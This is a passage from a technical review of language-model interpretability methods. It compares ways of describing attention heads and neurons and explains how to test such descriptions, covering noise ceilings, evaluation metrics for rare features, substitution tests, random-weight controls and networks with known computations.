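In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a feature, then average the products of query and key entries over pairs that match on that feature and, separately, over pairs that don't. They then decompose the difference between the two resulting matrices. Spike-triggered covariance also decomposes a difference between two matrices of averaged products, but it multiplies entries of a single input vector with each other rather than entries of a query with entries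 of a key.

The method was applied to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, followed by a question about which box holds the jam. Some heads located the box partly by the order in which the objects appeared, encoded in two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, encoded in nine or ten. Swapping both the order and identity components between the keys of two boxes moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. In heads that pick out items of a category, such as fruits, swapping the category component moved only some of the attention, so other features must contribute. The method can also measure how much of each score the chosen features leave unexplained.

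### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What it can express | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Any rule computable from the text, including grammar | Small preferences between words, unless someone writes them in | About $150 for all 1,664 heads in four models |
| Conditional logistic fit | A signed weight for each word or property, and competition between positions | Changes in the query, unless the fit includes products | A separate fit for each kind of current token, with up to 50,257 word weights in GPT-2 |
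| Singular value decomposition | All products of query and key directions | What the directions mean in words | Very little computation, but up to 64 pairs of directions to interpret |
| Contrastive covariance | The subspace for a chosen feature | Features that nobody thought to test | A few thousand specially written prompts |

The approaches work well together. A decomposition shows which directions in the query matter for a head, so the researcher can group current tokens by their values along those directions and fit one logistic filter per group. If the filters follow a rule of grammar, a program may be a shorter way to express that rule.

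All four describe one head at a time, and the head may be the wrong unit. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trains transformers on sequences governed by several independent hidden factors, so that the correct computation is known. The models kept the factors in separate directions of the stream, but their heads did not need to divide the computation the same way, because the task constrains only the sum of the heads' contributions. Kamath and colleagues found a related problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To change the answer about Aunt Sally, they had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, but they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a name, a later head starts to. A filter fitted to either head on ordinary text would not reveal this, since the later head takes over only when the first one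 fails.

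## How to test a fitted description

A filter, a list of rules and a program all predict activations, so a researcher can test them all the same way, by comparing their predictions with recorded activations. The scores are hard to interpret unless the researcher knows what a perfect description and a worthless one would score.

### The noise ceiling

Because a nerve cell's response is noisy, even a perfect model can explain only part of its variance, a share called the noise ceiling. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) warn in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* that standard scores such as correlation do not account for it.

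Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?* (2003), estimate the ceiling by repeating the same stimulus N times. They treat each response as a signal, which is the same every time, plus independent noise. A single response then has variance S + V, where S is the variance of the signal over time and V is the variance of the noise. Averaging the N responses leaves the signal unchanged and divides the noise variance by N, which gives S + V/N. Solving the two equations for S gives

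S = (N × variance of the average response − average variance of single responses) / (N − 1)

If ten single responses have an average variance of 5 and their average has a variance of 1.4, then the explainable variance S is (14 − 5)/9 = 1. A perfect model would therefore have an R² of only 1/5 = 0.2 on single responses, and a model with an R² of 0.1 explains half of the explainable variance.

Noise also affects the fit itself, making R² too high on the fitting data and too low on held-out data. Sahani and Linden therefore expressed both scores as shares of the signal variance, plotted them against each recording's noise level, and extrapolated to zero noise. They used 92 recordings from the auditory cortex of mice and rats that heard random chords. A linear model of the sound's energy at each frequency explained between 18% and 40% of the signal variance, and adding a fitted nonlinearity raised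 the held-out share by only about 3 percentage points. Both estimates were close to 100% for simulated cells that were linear apart from a rectifier, so the method does not produce low values by itself.

A language model component has no such noise, so V is zero and the ceiling is 1. Any shortfall is due to the description's inputs, its form or too little data.

Repeated measurements can help show whether a longer window or a better curve would improve the fit more. For a filter that covers the last 64 tokens, the researcher can take many 64-token windows, put ten different beginnings in front of each, and treat the ten activations as repeats. The average variance within each set of repeats, V, measures the effect of the earlier text. The remaining variance, S, is the most that any function of the window can explain. If S is 60% of the total variance and the filter has an R² of 0.55, a longer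 window will help more than a better curve. The beginnings have to be plausible for the words that follow, or the estimate will describe unnatural text.

### What each measure hides

Meyer and colleagues point out that correlation does not depend on the mean or scale of the predictions. If a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and a description predicts 0, 0, 0 and 8, the correlation is 1 but R² is −0.33. An error in mean or scale doesn't matter if the aim is to find out what the neuron responds to, but it does matter when predictions replace activations in the network. Oikarinen and Weng had to fit a scale and an offset before they could put their predictions into the running network.

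R² mostly reflects whatever varies most, which may be a single output for a whole feed-forward block, as in GPT-2's block 2, or the topic for a single neuron. If a neuron's activation has a variance of 3 between passages and 1 within them, a description that predicts only each passage's average has an R² of 0.75, although it doesn't predict which words in a passage activate the neuron. Neuroscientists can detect this problem with coherence, which measures the correlation separately for slow and fast fluctuations. With text, a researcher can subtract each passage's mean from both the activations and the predictions, then recompute R², which drops to zero in this example.

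Many tests of sparse features check only whether the feature is active, and their results can depend heavily on how often it is active in the test set. For example, if a description correctly predicts activity on 90% of active tokens and wrongly predicts it on 5% of inactive ones, a smaller share of its positive predictions will be correct when active tokens are rarer.

| Measure | Half of the tokens active | 0.1% of the tokens active |
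|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 95% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.12 |

If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens, a million tokens of ordinary text contain about 1,000 active ones. A description that finds 900 of them but also wrongly predicts activity on 5% of the other 999,000 tokens makes 49,950 false predictions. Only 900 of its 50,850 predictions of activity are correct, so its precision is under 2%. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a random active token gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one (counting ties as half), so it does not depend on how rare active tokens are. Accuracy is about 95% here and rises slightly as active tokens become rarer, but a description that never predicted activity would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

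For 90% precision on this feature, the description could wrongly predict activity on only about one inactive token in 10,000. Small balanced test sets cannot measure such a low rate. Friedman and colleagues used 50 inactive examples per feature in their final test, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests each neuron's description on 10 active and 10 silent examples. A description with no false positives among 50 inactive examples could still have a false-positive rate of about 6%. It is more efficient to measure precision directly by running the description over a large body of text, sampling the places where it predicts activity, and counting how many are active.

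Inactive examples are more informative if they resemble active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses random inactive examples and, separately, inactive examples on which a feature with a similar decoder vector is active. It also has two language models write descriptions and test each other's, so a misunderstanding peculiar to one model is less likely to raise the score.

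In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 evaluation measures by damaging correct descriptions. They started with labels showing which inputs contain the concept a neuron responds to. In one test they removed a random half of the positive labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases.

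Adding labels never lowered recall, and removing them lowered precision for only 46% of neurons. Only F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed both tests. Most of the other measures failed because they don't work for rare activations. For simulated neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall passed the test with added labels.

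How a researcher samples the inputs can matter as much as the measure. When Oikarinen and colleagues added labels, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with uniformly sampled inputs, but for only 60% when half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly. This mixed sampling is common in tests of language model descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random text alone, although its learned features still scored better than the baselines.

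### Written descriptions of GPT-2's neurons

OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL used this kind of mixed sample. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to predict the neuron's activations. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Roughly 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them.

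Their observational test covers errors in both directions. To find inputs that match the description but do not activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 matching words or phrases and put each into a sentence. To find inputs that activate the neuron but do not match, they searched a large body of text for activating tokens and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each matched the description. The neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday", but inactive on "Thursday" and active on "Philadelphia".

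On average, precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones contain information. But among these 300 neurons, F1 correlated at −0.1 with GPT-4's score, so a higher score did not indicate a better description.

GPT-4's score misses such errors because it uses only five random excerpts. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001", the error affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of those excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling test sentences from the description, so about half of them would contain "2001". The precision they measure still depends on which phrases GPT-3.5 generates, and these may be more typical than the matching phrases in ordinary text.

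Huang and colleagues used an intervention to test whether the model uses the neurons as the descriptions suggest. In their illustration, the model receives the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but some neurons are given the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. The actual tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. For each concept, Huang and colleagues ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had assigned them that concept, then swapped the activations of the highest-ranked ones.

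Neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, except for numbers, where their effect was somewhat larger. Neurons whose measured activations followed the concept had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

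This is strong evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against a description as an encoding model, because a neuron can respond reliably to years while hundreds of others carry the same information. An encoding model is only meant to predict the activation, and a substitution test checks that more directly.

### One neuron, different datasets

A description can also pass every test on one kind of text and fail on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. In those from novels, people took documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of bags and pockets. Each set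 had a clear theme, so a researcher who looked at only one set would have had no reason to doubt that its theme described the neuron.

The same happened with other neurons. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets. Across four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions in BERT's activation space seemed just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82% of sets.

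Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close neighbours that share a topic, and that topic depends on the collection's region. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found a pattern in just over half of the sets, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per set.

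Within a single collection, 23–30% of the word-neuron pairs checked had a steady trend, in which the word became more common or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairs had such a trend in all four collections.

An encoding model cannot estimate the weight of an input that never varies in the fitting text. If neuron 221 has positive weights for both song titles and opening dates, a model fitted to Quora questions that contain no opening dates will recover only the song-title weight. It may have a high R² on new Quora questions and an R² near zero on Wikipedia. The researcher should fit the model to several kinds of text and test it on a kind left out of the fit.

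A description's score can also depend on the sample of text used to test it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests descriptions of single weights and measures how much of the spread in their scores remains when the held-out text changes. The stable share was 85–90% in models trained to have few nonzero weights but barely half in an ordinary pretrained model, and this instability made ordinary models look more interpretable than they are. Scoring each description on several separate samples of text would reveal the problem.

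### A substitution test and its controls

In a substitution test, the description's predictions replace the component's activations while the model runs. A sound version has four steps:

1. Fit the description, including its scale and offset, on one set of documents.
2. Run the model on other documents with the predictions in place of the activations at every position.
3. Record how much the loss changes on each token.
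4. Repeat the run with each control and compare.

Oikarinen and Weng score the result as

score = 1 − (total change with the description) / (total change with the mean activation)

If the description changes the loss by 0.04 per token on average and the mean activation changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.6. The formula adds up absolute changes, so a decrease in loss on one input cannot cancel an increase on another.

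| Control | What replaces the activation | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Zero | Whether the component matters on this text |
| Mean activation | The component's average | Whether predicting the variation helps |
| Mismatched description | Predictions for a different passage | Whether the predictions match this particular text |
| Random weights | Nothing: the researcher repeats the fit on an untrained copy | How well the method scores without any learned computation |

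Deletion alone is too weak a baseline. If a neuron's activation is usually close to 5, setting it to zero is a drastic change, so any description that always predicts 5 will look good by comparison. A mismatched description can also be too weak a baseline if its predictions fall outside the neuron's usual range. Using the same description's predictions for another passage avoids this problem because they have the same mean and spread.

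If a component hardly affects the loss, almost any description of it will pass a test that measures only how much the loss rises when the description's prediction replaces the real activation. If deleting a neuron raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.001, replacing its activation with any moderate value will probably change the loss just as little, so a rise of 0.001 is not evidence for the description. Dividing by the rise in loss from substituting the mean activation does not help much, because the score becomes a ratio of two tiny numbers and depends mostly on which tokens are in the sample. Hayes and colleagues found this problem with the attention heads that their programs matched best, many of which the model could do without.

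Researchers should therefore report the effect of deletion next to every substitution score. They should also test more than the tokens where deletion changes the loss most. Deleting a component has no effect where its activation is already zero, and a description may wrongly predict activity on those tokens. The test should include weak activations too, since in the image classifier that Oikarinen and Weng studied, the half of the images that activated a neuron least still accounted for 23% of its effect.

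Replacing many components at once makes the effect easier to measure, but the errors then interact. If the language model will generate text with the description in place, the test should include generation, because fitted models of nerve cells can predict well one step ahead but become unstable when they receive their own output.

### What random networks score

The loss is not useful for an untrained network, which predicts text badly with or without the substitution. The researcher can instead compare R² or description scores between the trained and untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random weights. In many settings, written descriptions predicted the features' activity about as well for the random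 versions as for the trained ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only slightly from random starting values. These restricted autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

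The descriptions may still be true despite these results, since a unit with random weights is a function of the text and a description may predict it correctly. But a high score cannot show that training produced the unit or that the model relies on it. If an LN fit has an R² of 0.6 on a trained neuron and 0.55 on its untrained counterpart, most of the fit may come from the statistics of the text and the network's architecture.

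### Networks with known answers

The most direct way to test a fitting method is to apply it to a network whose computation the researcher already knows. The researcher can build such a network by writing a program in RASP, a small language for the operations that a transformer can perform, and compiling it into weights.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write network weights directly, without training. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. A larger network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative has one neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns and an attention layer that detects earlier negations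 such as "not".

Their network for the greatest common divisor repeats a block of three rectified neurons. Each repeat replaces the numbers A and B with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, so 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4. The first output is

|A − B| = max(0, A − B) + max(0, B − A)

so it has the filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose a researcher draws A and B independently and uniformly from the same range and tries to recover these filters from the output. The response-weighted average is zero, because reflecting both numbers about the middle of the range leaves |A − B| unchanged. Weighting the inputs by the response, as spike-triggered covariance does, raises the variance along A − B by 80%, which correctly identifies that direction. But it also lowers the variance along A + B by 40%, although the output does not depend on the sum. The second direction appears because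 uniform inputs are not Gaussian: when A and B are far apart, their sum must be near the middle of its range. On an unfamiliar neuron, the researcher might have reported it as suppression.

Mehta and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions of their networks were sufficient. An agent described each network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt it from the description and the task. The rebuilt networks for the 13 tasks all reached 100% accuracy. This is weak evidence on its own, because an agent familiar with sorting can write a sorting network without a description. Mehta and colleagues therefore had other sessions build networks from the task alone. Networks rebuilt from descriptions had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while those built without descriptions had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks' predictions correlated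 with the originals' at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.51 for networks built without descriptions.

Hand-written networks are easy cases because their weights are meant to be readable. Korznikov and colleagues built a harder test from artificial 100-entry activation vectors, where each vector was the sum of about 20 active features out of 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.
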